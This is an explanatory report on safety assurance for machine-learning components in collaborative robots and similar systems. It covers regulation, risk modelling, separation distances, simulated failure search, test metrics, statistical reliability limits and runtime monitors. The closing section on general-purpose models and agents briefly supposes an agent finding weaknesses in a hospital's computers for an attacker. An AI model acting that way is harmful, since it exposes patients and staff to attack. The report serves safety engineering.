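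Calling a system "advisory" doesn't remove the safety obligations that apply to machinery or nuclear sites. A robotic arm that moves beside a worker is a machine however it is marketed, and a nuclear licensee remains responsible for a safety decision even if software suggested it. A minor advisory role may still justify less evidence.

| Regime | Evidence | Who judges | Is the person covered? | Status in December 2026 | Avoidable as "advice"? |
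|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Risk assessment; tests of protective functions | Manufacturer and integrator | As someone to protect and a possible misuser | Published; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Conformity with health and safety requirements | Manufacturer; notified body for self-evolving safety components | Mainly as someone to protect | Applies from 20 January 2027; added AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | No |
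| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, data quality, accuracy, design for oversight | Provider for most listed uses; usually a notified body for products | Yes, but with no required catch rate | Applies from 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (products) | Sometimes, if failure would not endanger anyone |
| EASA | Performance within stated limits; data; a realistic human role; monitoring | Aviation authorities | Yes | Ordinary certification applies; AI rules are proposals | No, though tools with fully verified output may not need qualification |
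| FDA | Safety and effectiveness for devices; no review before sale for excluded software | FDA for devices; developer for excluded software | Varies for devices; the exclusion assumes the doctor can review the basis | Law in force; guidance of 29 January 2026 is current | Often, within the four conditions |
| UK nuclear regulation | Safety case for the site | Licensee, then ONR | Yes, as part of the site | Existing law applies; no separate AI regime | No |

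## How is a system that works with people assured, step by step?

A company that installs a robot arm beside people has to assess the risks, but the rules largely leave open how to do this when part of the arm's behaviour comes from machine learning. The team behind the sorting arm in Bolzano has proposed that engineers start with an ordinary risk assessment and add a model of the conditions that affect the learned software. The engineers then run simulations in which a search program looks for cases where the arm and the worker come too close together, and use these failures to improve the system.

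### The ISO 12100 loop

The ordinary risk assessment follows ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine design. The engineers first set out what the machine is for, who will be near it and how people might foreseeably misuse it. Then they go through a loop:

1. Identify the hazards, such as the moving arm or a sharp gripper.
2. Evaluate the risk, by estimating how likely and how severe the harm is and deciding whether that is tolerable.
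3. Reduce any risk that is not tolerable, then start again.

They start again because a protective measure can create a new hazard. A fence that keeps workers away from the arm may also leave a gap where the arm can crush a hand.

*Validating Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2021) gives the order of preference for safety measures in EU machinery law: inherently safe design, then protective devices, then organisational measures such as training. On the sorting line, engineers should consider a slower arm first, then a light curtain, and then a warning sign, which works only if the worker remembers it.

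The first step is to identify hazards, and the later steps depend on it because nobody can reduce a risk they haven't noticed. Huck (2024), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, writes that engineers still identify hazards mostly through reasoning, experience and checklists, which works for simple installations but less well for complex ones. A system can be dangerous even if every part meets its specification. For example, a camera may take 0.3 seconds to report a hand, as specified, while the braking system was designed for a sensor that takes 0.1 seconds.

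### Building the risk model

The Bolzano team's model makes the conditions for an accident explicit. Camilli, Felderer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI*, adapted an existing notation called RiskML, which came from work on choosing open-source software. The main elements are:

| Element | Meaning | Example from the sorting line |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Something a person involved wants to achieve or preserve | The arm does not touch the worker |
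| Situation | Circumstances in which a risk can arise | Close interaction |
| Indicator | An observable sign of the situation | The worker and the arm are in a shared space |
| Event | A change that can damage a goal | The distance becomes insufficient |
| Condition | A measurable limit that defines the event | The distance is less than *x* |
| Domain feature | A quantity in the surroundings that can affect the learned component | Light level, conveyor speed, speed of the worker's movement |

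When the worker and the arm interact closely, the distance between them may become too small, which threatens the goal of avoiding contact. Avoiding contact supports successful collaboration, which in turn supports trust. The model also has a branch for the worker's training of the arm, where poor AI quality threatens accurate learning. The model therefore covers a badly trained classifier even if it has not injured anyone.

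Camilli and colleagues added domain features to RiskML, each with a range. The worker's speed, for example, can vary from 0 to 2 metres per second and the arm's from 0.5 to 2. These ranges are assumptions about the workplace. If the modeller sets the lowest light level at 200 lux, no simulation will cover a hall lit at 50 lux. But the assumption is written down, so a reviewer who knows the conditions on the night shift can object to it.

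In their longer paper later that year, Adigun and colleagues included a case in which the conveyor's speed rises from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second. An object then crosses a one-metre picking area in 2 seconds instead of 10. The arm has less time to classify and grasp it, and the worker has less time to correct a mistake. The factory could use a faster arm, but the worker would then have to stay further away from it.

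### How far apart must the worker and the arm be?

The model needs a value for *x*. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots, supplies one in the form of the protective separation distance. This is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. The formula, as *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces it, is:

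S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

At constant speeds, the terms are:

- **S_h**, the distance the person can cover before the arm has stopped. It equals the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the arm's reaction time and its stopping time.
- **S_r**, the distance the arm covers before it begins to brake, which is its speed multiplied by the reaction time.
- **S_s**, the distance the arm covers while braking.
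- **C**, the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- **Z_d**, the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- **Z_r**, the uncertainty in the arm's position.

If no sensor measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates the minimum separation between a person and an arm that moves at 5 metres per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 0.1 seconds. The result is only 0.236 metres, but it leaves out the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives 1.17 metres for different equipment.

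Suppose the sorting arm moves at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. The left-hand column of figures below gives its separation distance, using invented values for the last three terms. The right-hand column adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time because the vision software takes that much longer to report the worker.

| Term | Original software | 0.2 s slower |
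|---|---|---|
| S_h | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
| S_r | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 m |
| S_s | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| **S_p** | **1.15 m** | **1.67 m** |

The delay adds 0.52 metres, because the worker and the arm can approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second for another 0.2 seconds. If the arm can reach 0.8 metres in every direction and the factory marks out a fixed circle around it, the circle grows from about 12 square metres to 19.

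The factory could instead keep the original distance and slow the arm. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) rearranges the formula to find the highest speed allowed at a given distance. If the stopping time falls in proportion to speed, the sorting arm would have to slow from 1.0 to about 0.48 metres per second. With slower perception, the factory therefore loses either floor space or output, even if the software never makes a mistake.

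The longest delay is the one that counts. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured it by flashing a light bulb in front of the camera and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because the software had to finish processing that picture before it could start on one that showed the flash. It therefore did most of its work twice.

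Detecting people well can raise a robot's output. Bricher and Müller's software located people, and in some versions individual body parts, and slowed a robot arm according to how close they were. In a screwing task on a real arm, it cut cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They describe the work as a feasibility study rather than a system a factory could install, and the experiments had few subjects and repetitions.

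The separation distance protects the worker only if the software detects them. Z_d allows for an error of a few centimetres in the person's position, but no term in the formula covers a person the software fails to detect. A learned component can miss a person in conditions that nobody thought to check, so the Bolzano team searches for such conditions in simulation.

### Searching for failures

The engineers turn each situation in the risk model into a scenario that a simulator can run. Camilli and colleagues call these scenarios "assurance cases", although the term usually means a written argument. A simulated arm sorts objects next to a simulated worker, and a monitor checks the distance between them. The run fails if that distance ever falls below *x*.

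This is closed-loop testing, in which the software's outputs affect its later inputs. In an ordinary test of a vision model, engineers give it stored pictures and count its mistakes, and every missed hand counts the same. In the simulation, missing a hand for one frame may be harmless if the arm is far away, but missing it for ten frames in a row may let the arm hit the hand. Camilli and colleagues note that researchers usually regard tests without this loop as more optimistic.

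Simulating every combination would take too long. Six domain features with ten values each give a million scenarios, which would take almost two years to run at one minute each. The team therefore uses search algorithms that use the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenarios. If the worker and the arm stay 90 centimetres apart in one scenario and 30 in another, the program tries more scenarios like the second, even if both runs pass, because these are more likely to reveal a failure.

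Such a search can find failures, but it can't prove there are none. It also doesn't show how often failures will happen, because the program deliberately picks dangerous conditions. Camilli and colleagues propose feeding the results back into the risk model by estimating which ranges of each feature matter most. They suggest that wider ranges loosely mean a higher likelihood of risk. But the light in the hall may almost never fall within a wide range, yet fall within a narrow one every evening. To estimate the risk, engineers also need records of conditions in the actual hall.

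### From failures to repairs

Engineers can't tell from a list of failed runs what to change, so Adigun and colleagues proposed training a decision tree on the results. A decision tree is a simple model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, chosen to separate failures from successes as cleanly as possible.

One of their cases is an illuminance (the amount of light that reaches a surface) below 100. Suppose 60 of 1,000 simulated runs fail (all the run counts here are invented). The tree first splits the runs at an illuminance of 100, with 52 failures among the 200 dim runs and 8 among the 800 brighter ones. It then splits the dim runs by conveyor speed, with 48 failures among the 100 runs with a fast belt and 4 among the 100 with a slow belt. The engineers can read this as a rule to expect failures when the hall is dim and the belt is fast.

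The engineers can then redesign the system or retrain the software. A redesign might add lamps, or a sensor that slows the belt when the light drops. Retraining would give the vision component more pictures of hands in dim light. The ISO 12100 order of preference ranks either change above telling workers to be careful at night. After the change, the engineers have to run the search again, because retraining can make the software better on dim pictures but worse on others.

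The rule describes a pattern and may not identify the cause. In a dim hall with a fast belt, the vision component may be missing the hand, or it may be reporting the hand correctly while the controller brakes too late. More training pictures would help only in the first case. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024) therefore separately examines failures that occurred despite adequate predictions from the vision model, since these can point to flaws in the control software. A simulator makes this easier because it holds the true position of every object. The engineers can give the controller the hand's true position instead of the camera's estimate and see whether the arm still gets too close.

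### Why counting failures was misleading

Two years after the original proposal, members of the team tested the search step by comparing four search algorithms on a simulated collaborative robot (Adigun, Huck and colleagues, 2023, *Risk-driven Online Testing and Test Case Diversity Analysis*). The algorithms looked for scenarios in which the robot's arm came close to the person, and also took into account their relative speed. Felderer, one of the four researchers, describes 20 runs of 400 simulated scenarios each in the slides *Risk-driven Testing and Certification in Simulated Environments*.

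Random search, the baseline, chose scenarios without using the results of earlier ones. The genetic algorithm combined and altered the most dangerous scenarios it had found. The evolution strategy was similar but relied more on small random changes. Simulated annealing moved from one scenario to a similar one, and sometimes accepted a safer scenario to avoid getting stuck.

All three guided algorithms found more failures than random search, and the genetic algorithm found the most. But when the researchers grouped similar failures into clusters, the evolution strategy and simulated annealing had more clusters than the genetic algorithm, so they had found more ways for the system to fail.

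The number of different kinds of failure a search finds matters as well as the total, because one repair often removes a whole cluster of similar failures. Suppose one search finds 60 failures, all of them with a fast robot arm and a worker reaching from the left, and another finds 30 failures of five different kinds. The second search is far more useful because it has found five problems, while the first has found only one.

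The researchers also checked whether the clusters were meaningful. For each failure, they ranked the features by how much each seemed to contribute, then measured how much the rankings differed between failures, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median difference was about 0.25 within a cluster and 0.65 between clusters. So failures in different clusters probably had different causes, though the rankings are estimates.

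Research on self-driving cars has found the same kind of repetition. *Dynasto* (2026) reduced about 200 distinct failures of each driving system to about 12 patterns. A genetic algorithm found slightly more patterns than random search, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sometimes an algorithm can increase both the number and the variety of failures found. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* found 50% more failures with a genetic algorithm than with random search in one robot task and 26% more in another, and the failures were also more varied. Engineers should therefore measure variety directly, since the best algorithm differs between systems.

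The 2023 experiment also ranked the domain features. The robot's speed mattered most, followed by the person's speed and how long each of them waited. The three light features mattered less, and Felderer infers that the vision component is fairly robust to changes in lighting.

That inference is reasonable for the simulated cell, but it may not hold for a real one. The search partly measured danger by relative speed, so speed was likely to rank highly however the vision component performed. The average ranking could also be low despite a sudden failure in very dim light, if few scenarios were that dim. And simulated light may lack the glare and flicker of a real factory.

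### Simulating workers who make mistakes

The Bolzano model mostly varies the conditions of the work, but workers also do unexpected things, such as skipping a step or leaning over a barrier to pick up a dropped part. Tom Huck, who also worked on the 2023 experiment, developed a method at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that searches for dangerous behaviour by the worker.

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, simulated a robot cell with fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain. They deliberately built a flaw into each of three versions of the cell. A search program then had 200 attempts to make the simulated worker collide with the robot. The worker could walk, turn and lean in 30 combinations, and each attempt consisted of eight such movements, which gives about 656 billion possible sequences. Two versions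 of the program learned from earlier attempts, with a reward for bringing the worker close to a fast-moving robot. The table shows how many times out of ten each search found the flaw.

| Flaw | Random search | Guided search, version 1 | Guided search, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner covers too narrow a zone | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Robot's elbow extends into a maintenance bay | 3 | 8 | 9 |
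| Part of the fence is missing | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Guided search did much better, but it missed the protruding elbow in three of 20 runs. A factory that ran the search once and found nothing could still have a serious flaw.

In the next experiment, the simulated worker made mistakes in a longer job. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) models someone who carries parts to a robot while a driverless vehicle takes the finished ones away. The worker can walk to the other station, pick up a part, wait or put a part down. Six actions in a row give 4,096 sequences, but only 266 are possible, since nobody can put down a part they aren't holding.

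The program first simulated sequences close to the correct one, on the assumption that a worker is more likely to make one mistake than four. It gave each run a risk score:

- The score is 0 if the robot moves too slowly to be dangerous. A typical threshold is 0.25 metres per second.
- If the robot is faster but does not touch the worker, the score is e^(−d), where d is the distance between them in the simulation. It approaches 1 as they get closer.
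- If the robot hits the worker at a dangerous speed, the score is 1 plus the collision force divided by the permitted force for that part of the body.

A score above 1.7, meaning a collision at more than 70% of the permitted force, counted as unsafe. For the riskiest sequences, the program then varied the worker's walking speed and where they put the part, to see whether it could make the score worse.

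This search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences in 500 simulation runs, compared with 26.7 for random search. It had no advantage with 300 runs, when it found 16.9 compared with 17.2. A variant that chose sequences partly by chance did worse than random search with either number of runs, because it wasted runs on low-risk sequences.

Guided search also failed to beat random search in *SASSI* (Lesage and Alexander, 2021), a University of York study that simulated a robot arm carrying metal parts to a welder. The researchers first listed the hazards and the unsafe actions that could lead to them, such as the arm moving while something blocked the cell. Their program then favoured scenarios in which more of these occurred. The lists did help them narrow down the scenarios and identify gaps in safety. The guided search may have had no advantage because the simulated operator stood still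 throughout each run, which left the program less behaviour to exploit.

Guided search is therefore worth trying, but engineers should run a random search alongside it to see whether the guidance helps. Huck's thesis also describes a trade-off between how detailed a simulation is and what share of possible behaviours a program can cover. Huck proposes searching a simple model exhaustively for suspicious sequences, then using a detailed model to check whether they lead to a collision. This did better overall than risk-guided search, though guided search had some advantages in certain cases.

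### How AMLAS and SACE differ

The searches produce evidence, but somebody still has to argue that the evidence is enough. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York have published two guides to building that argument. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS, 2021) covers the learned component, and Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE, 2022) covers the whole system.

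An engineer using AMLAS for the sorting arm would start with what the system needs from the vision component, such as reporting a hand within 60 centimetres. The engineer would turn this into testable requirements, then justify the training data, the training method, the tests of the finished model and its installation in the arm. Each stage produces documents and part of a written assurance case. If the training pictures came only from the day shift, the gap should become apparent when the engineer has to argue that the data match the place where the arm will be used.

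With SACE, the engineer would start from the hall and the people in it. The guide covers hazardous scenarios, the limits within which the system can operate safely, its design and possible failures, and what happens if it leaves those limits. The last is especially relevant to a factory where somebody may change the lamps.

The Bolzano method is narrower but more concrete. It gives engineers a program that looks for failures, whereas AMLAS and SACE guide them through the argument and leave the choice of test methods largely to them. The approaches could be used together, with the risk model supplying hazardous scenarios for a SACE argument and the search results serving as evidence in it. The guides would help a team explain why its tests were sufficient, which even hundreds of simulated failures would not show, and the search would make the team less likely to base a well-organised argument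 on weak tests.

### Use outside simulation

The arm in Bolzano is real, but the published tests of the search method took place in simulation, as did the experiments by Huck and colleagues and by Lesage and Alexander. Huck and colleagues planted the flaws in their experiments, so their results show that a program can find known flaws, but not how many unknown ones it would find in a working factory.

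Nobody appears to have tested the whole Bolzano loop either. The 2023 experiment covered the search and the analysis of failures, and Felderer's slides still list decision trees and rule extraction as a further challenge. There is no published case in which engineers took a rule from the tree, repaired the system and then measured fewer dangerous approaches on a real line.

Industry has shown some interest. *Development of a Simulation-based Risk Assessment Tool for HRC Applications* (Huck, Ledermann and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool, worked on with researchers at the robot manufacturer ABB, that helps users find hazards early in development. This is a sensible first use because a light curtain is easy to move in a computer model. But a joint research tool doesn't show that factories routinely use the method.

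*Validating Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration* describes more practical help for testing real robots. COVR, a European project, wrote step-by-step instructions for safety measurements on collaborative robots and put them online. According to the paper, users, manufacturers and integrators often don't know which standards apply or how to show that they comply, and this slows adoption. The researchers base this on their own experience rather than a survey. If they are right, a clear test procedure may do more to widen use in the near term than a better search algorithm.

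To rely on the simulations, engineers would have to compare them with a real cell. They could replay the most dangerous simulated scenarios on the actual arm, with a dummy hand in place of the worker's, and check whether the distances and stopping times match. Aerospace engineers already make such comparisons. Felderer describes a German Aerospace Center project that simulates the design, manufacture and testing of aircraft parts and has compared the results with real production and tests. The comparison satisfied the project's engineers, but they still listed gaining credibility with the authorities as future work.

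## What makes strong evidence about the AI part hard to get?

Engineers can measure how fast a robot arm stops, but they have no equally good way to measure how reliably its software detects a hand. Four of the open problems that Adigun and colleagues listed in assuring collaborative AI concern the learned component: risk assessments that leave out machine learning, unrealistic test inputs, no agreed definition of acceptable behaviour, and hazards that nobody can trace to a cause. Research in 2025 and 2026 made some progress on these problems but solved none. A statistical limit would remain even with better methods, because it takes a very long time to show that something rarely fails.

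### When has a neural network had enough tests?

Risk assessment has changed least. In 2022 the robot standards did not describe how to deal with machine learning. The main changes listed for the 2025 edition don't include machine learning, and the EU's AI requirements for machinery are still to come.

Even with such rules, an assessor would need to know when a team has tested a learned component enough. For ordinary software, engineers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that the tests have run. A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, each of which turns several numbers into one. It has no comparable instructions, so in 2017 researchers proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a chosen output level.

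Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, checked whether higher neuron coverage makes for better tests. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks that classified pictures or steered a car. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive link between coverage and finding defects, while 33 showed a negative link. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural. The defects were errors the researchers provoked by slightly altering images, so the experiment doesn't directly measure faults in service. Still, it is hard to see how a team could justify citing high neuron coverage as evidence of thorough testing.

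Neural Coverage, a successor from 2023, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that this score can fall when engineers add tests. If a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The designers suggested ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests, and it changed by up to 10% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The score also has no maximum, so no value means that testing is complete.

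### Inputs that could really occur

Many tests of neural networks use adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network changes its answer. Adigun and colleagues complained that such inputs are often unrealistic. A network's failure on an image that no camera would ever record is weak evidence of how it would perform in a factory.

Researchers have since worked hard on the realism of simulated tests, especially for self-driving cars. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. About 76% of the studies tried to reduce those differences, mainly by making scenarios, road users and sensor data more realistic.

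A simulated image that looks realistic to a person may not affect a network the way a photograph does. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, matched simulated driving scenes with real video and gave both to two networks that choose a steering angle. In 96.7% of the pairs, one network's average error on the simulated scene was within 2.5 degrees of its average error on the real one. For the other network, this was true of only 68.5% of the pairs. The researchers suspect that the second network relied too heavily on the texture of real images. A team therefore can't validate a simulator once for every network.

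### Which errors matter?

Adigun and colleagues noted that engineers had no systematic way to link errors in a learned component to faults in the whole system, which makes it hard to say what behaviour is acceptable from the component.

Ul Haq and colleagues showed how far offline and closed-loop test results can diverge by putting the same two steering networks through 50 simulated scenarios in both kinds of test. In the offline test, a network received a fixed series of images and passed if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, it steered a simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

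| Network | Failed offline | Failed closed-loop | Passed offline but failed closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 24 | 46 | 22 (44% of scenarios) |
| Chauffeur | 24 | 41 | 17 (34% of scenarios) |

No scenario failed offline but passed in the closed loop. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree on every image, but the errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres off centre. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), a longer study by the same researchers, reached the same conclusion. A stricter offline limit would have caught more of the failures, but without the closed-loop runs nobody would have known how strict to make it.

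Closed-loop testing has since become common in the car industry. According to *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), most practitioners use it in simulation before they test on the road, because physical tests are expensive and complex. Linking component errors to system faults has proved harder. Only 61 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped in 2026 measured more than one of perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even measuring several of these doesn't establish that a particular perception error changes the result of a safety test. So engineers can define acceptable behaviour for the whole cell, such as no dangerous contact, but often can't work out from this how accurate the vision software must be.

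### Tracing a failure to its cause

Failures have become easier to trace in systems that have separate parts. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles. One of their two driving systems had separate parts for detecting obstacles and planning a path around them. On the harder track, this system failed in 4 of 8 real runs. When the researchers gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, the system completed all 8, so the fault lay in the detection.

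They couldn't do this with the other system, a single network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, because it had no point where they could replace a wrong position with a right one.

Adigun and colleagues hoped that explainable AI, which tries to show why a model gave a certain output, would help with such cases. But *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that explanations are often misleading and that small changes to an input can distort them. Bloomfield and Rushby mention recent progress in matching groups of neurons to concepts, but think this is still some way from the understanding that assurance requires. Engineers can therefore sometimes show that the vision network caused a failure, but usually not what went wrong inside it.

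### Three million hours without a failure

If engineers can't understand a component well enough to predict its failures, they can run it and count the failures. Suppose the sorting arm makes dangerous contact at a constant rate of *r* times an hour. The probability of running for *n* hours without a failure is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. So after *n* hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

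The engineers need about 3 million hours without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in a million hours. That would take about 342 cells running day and night for a year, or 1,500 cells working a single shift of 2,000 hours a year. If the arm fails once during the trial, they need about 4.7 million hours.

A stricter target requires proportionally more testing. For commercial aircraft, the limit on catastrophic failures is about one in a billion flight hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that a billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion about conventional software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, so the problem isn't peculiar to AI. But engineers can examine how conventional software works, and they rely on that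 much more than on hours of testing.

The calculation also rests on generous assumptions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states the usual ones, that failures are independent and their probability is constant. For the sorting arm, the probability may depend on the light. Suppose 95% of the 3 million hours were in bright halls and 5% in dim ones. The engineers then have only 150,000 hours of evidence about dim halls, which supports a bound of one failure in 50,000 hours. A factory that runs mostly in dim light would be relying on a bound 20 times weaker than the advertised one. For this reason, *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate failure rate for each kind of situation. This makes better use of limited evidence, but it requires knowing which situations matter.

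### What retraining does to the evidence

The bound also applies only to the software that ran during those hours. Engineers often retrain a model to correct its mistakes, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour enough that earlier evidence no longer represents it.

If the manufacturer retrains the software every month, each version runs for only about 250,000 hours across the 342 cells. If there are no failures in that time, the data support a bound of one failure in 83,000 hours. If each arm instead learns from its own workers, as the one in Bolzano does, the cells no longer run the same software. A year without failures in one cell, or 8,760 hours, supports a bound of one failure in 2,920 hours, and even that is too optimistic because the arm keeps changing during the year.

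These figures exclude all evidence from before a change, which is usually too strict. Retraining the vision software doesn't affect the brakes, so the old stopping tests still count. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) recommend future research on methods for working out which evidence still holds after a change and which claims need new measurements. Until such methods exist, a manufacturer that finds a flaw may have to choose between correcting it and keeping its safety record.

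### The circle of evidence and use

A manufacturer with ten pilot cells would need 34 years to collect 3 million hours. It would need hundreds of customers to collect them in one year. But if customers, insurers and regulators insist on strong evidence first, it won't get the customers it needs to produce that evidence.

This obstacle prevents progress unless there are good sources of evidence besides operating hours. Engineers have tried to avoid it with simulation, gradual release and monitors that limit what the AI can do.

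### Simulated hours

A thousand computers can simulate 3 million hours far sooner than 342 cells can run them. The 3/*n* rule then gives a bound on the failure rate in the simulator, which may be higher or lower than the real rate. The model-car experiment compared real runs on the harder track with three substitutes. The first was fully simulated. In the second, a real car moved around the track but received simulated sensor data. The third, mixed reality, added virtual objects to the real car's sensor data.

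| Driving system | Real failures | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In full simulation, the modular system looked safe, although it failed half the time in the real tests. The other system never failed in those tests, but simulation made it look hopeless. Running more simulations would not have helped, because every run would have contained the same modelling errors. Mixed reality matched the real results much better, but it needs a physical car running in real time, so it can't produce millions of hours of testing quickly. The experiment was also small, with one model car and two rooms.

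Simulation can contribute evidence if engineers check it against reality for the claim they want to make. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, accepts some virtual tests if the manufacturer validates its model and physical tests confirm the results. But its procedure allows the simulated car to have perfect perception. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) therefore caution that passing doesn't show that the real car perceives its surroundings reliably, which is often the main doubt about a learned component.

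### Starting small, with prior evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby's bootstrapping, in which use grows in stages, also avoids this circularity. Philip Koopman, who works on self-driving car safety, criticises staged release that rests only on tests and growing experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he does accept staged release when engineers have justified confidence beforehand.

That condition is hard to meet for a neural network, because engineers don't understand it well enough to be confident that it has no faults. Bootstrapping therefore works well for the arm's brakes and speed controller but poorly for its vision software.

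A failure during the early stages can also do lasting damage to the argument. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, under some cautious starting assumptions, no amount of failure-free operation after a single failure is enough. Part of the original confidence came from the possibility that the software had no faults at all, and the failure rules that out. Airlines and aircraft manufacturers respond by investigating each incident and correcting the fault. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which this improves long-run safety even if some repairs are imperfect. But correcting a neural network usually means retraining it, which weakens the record the engineers were trying to build.

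### Monitors around the AI

A runtime monitor, which checks a system while it operates and intervenes if something goes wrong, can greatly reduce the evidence that engineers need about the AI. Suppose the arm's AI would make a dangerous movement at most once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to stop at most one in 1,000 of those movements. A dangerous movement would then get through at most once in a million hours.

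By the 3/*n* rule, the engineers can support the first figure with 3,000 hours without a dangerous movement, which takes one cell about four months, and the second with 3,000 successful interventions on a test bench. Both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, and the engineers don't need 342 cells. But the test cases must resemble the mistakes the AI really makes. If the AI errs mainly in dim light and the monitor works badly in dim light, tests in a bright room will overestimate the monitor's reliability.

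For this to work, the monitor has to be simple enough to assure by ordinary means. A light curtain meets that requirement, but it stops the arm whenever a hand enters the shared space, so the worker and the arm can't work there together. A conventional controller that limits the arm's speed and force suits shared work better. If the arm has a blunt gripper and carries a light part, it can then get the worker's position wrong without injuring them, but a blade may injure them even if it touches them slowly.

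Crude interventions can be so disruptive that nobody wants to use the system. Nuclear power stations reduce this problem by using three layers of systems. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects the plant if it drifts towards unsafe conditions, and a separately assured shutdown system is the last resort. The limitation system doesn't need the strongest assurance, because its purpose is to make expensive shutdowns rare.

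A monitor is much less useful if it depends on the same perception as the AI. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that checked the car's planned path against the same faulty information could have approved that path.

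No simple monitor can tell whether scan-reading software has missed a tumour, because the monitor would have to do the same difficult job itself. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend monitors that look for warning signs, such as images unlike those in the training data. They cite software for finding polyps, which are growths in the bowel. Its detection rate fell significantly when the medical centre or the lighting changed. A monitor could detect such a change and alert a doctor. But the software can also miss a polyp in an ordinary image, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands how widely these monitors work. They illustrate their own framework with a design for a heart-disease system rather than a trial of one.

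Monitors are therefore a good way to avoid the circularity for the sorting arm, because engineers can limit the physical harm without solving the AI's task. They help much less with the scan software.

### General-purpose models and agents

The sorting arm has one job, so engineers can say what counts as a failure. People use general-purpose language models for many jobs, and Bloomfield and Rushby write that for some of them the only available test of a correct answer is "I know it when I see it". Without a definition of failure, engineers cannot count failures or apply the 3/*n* rule. The trials are also hard to choose, because the questions hospital staff ask a model this month may not resemble next month's.

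The many rare defects in these models make testing still harder. Suppose a model has 10,000 defects, each of which affects one request in 10 million. Together they cause a failure in about one request in 1,000, but finding and correcting one of them barely lowers that rate.

Errors can also build up in agents, which carry out a series of actions on a computer. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a 200-step task correctly only about 82% of the time. As with the steering networks, testing single steps would make the agent look much more reliable than testing the whole task. An agent can also cause harm without making errors, for example by finding weaknesses in a hospital's computers for an attacker.

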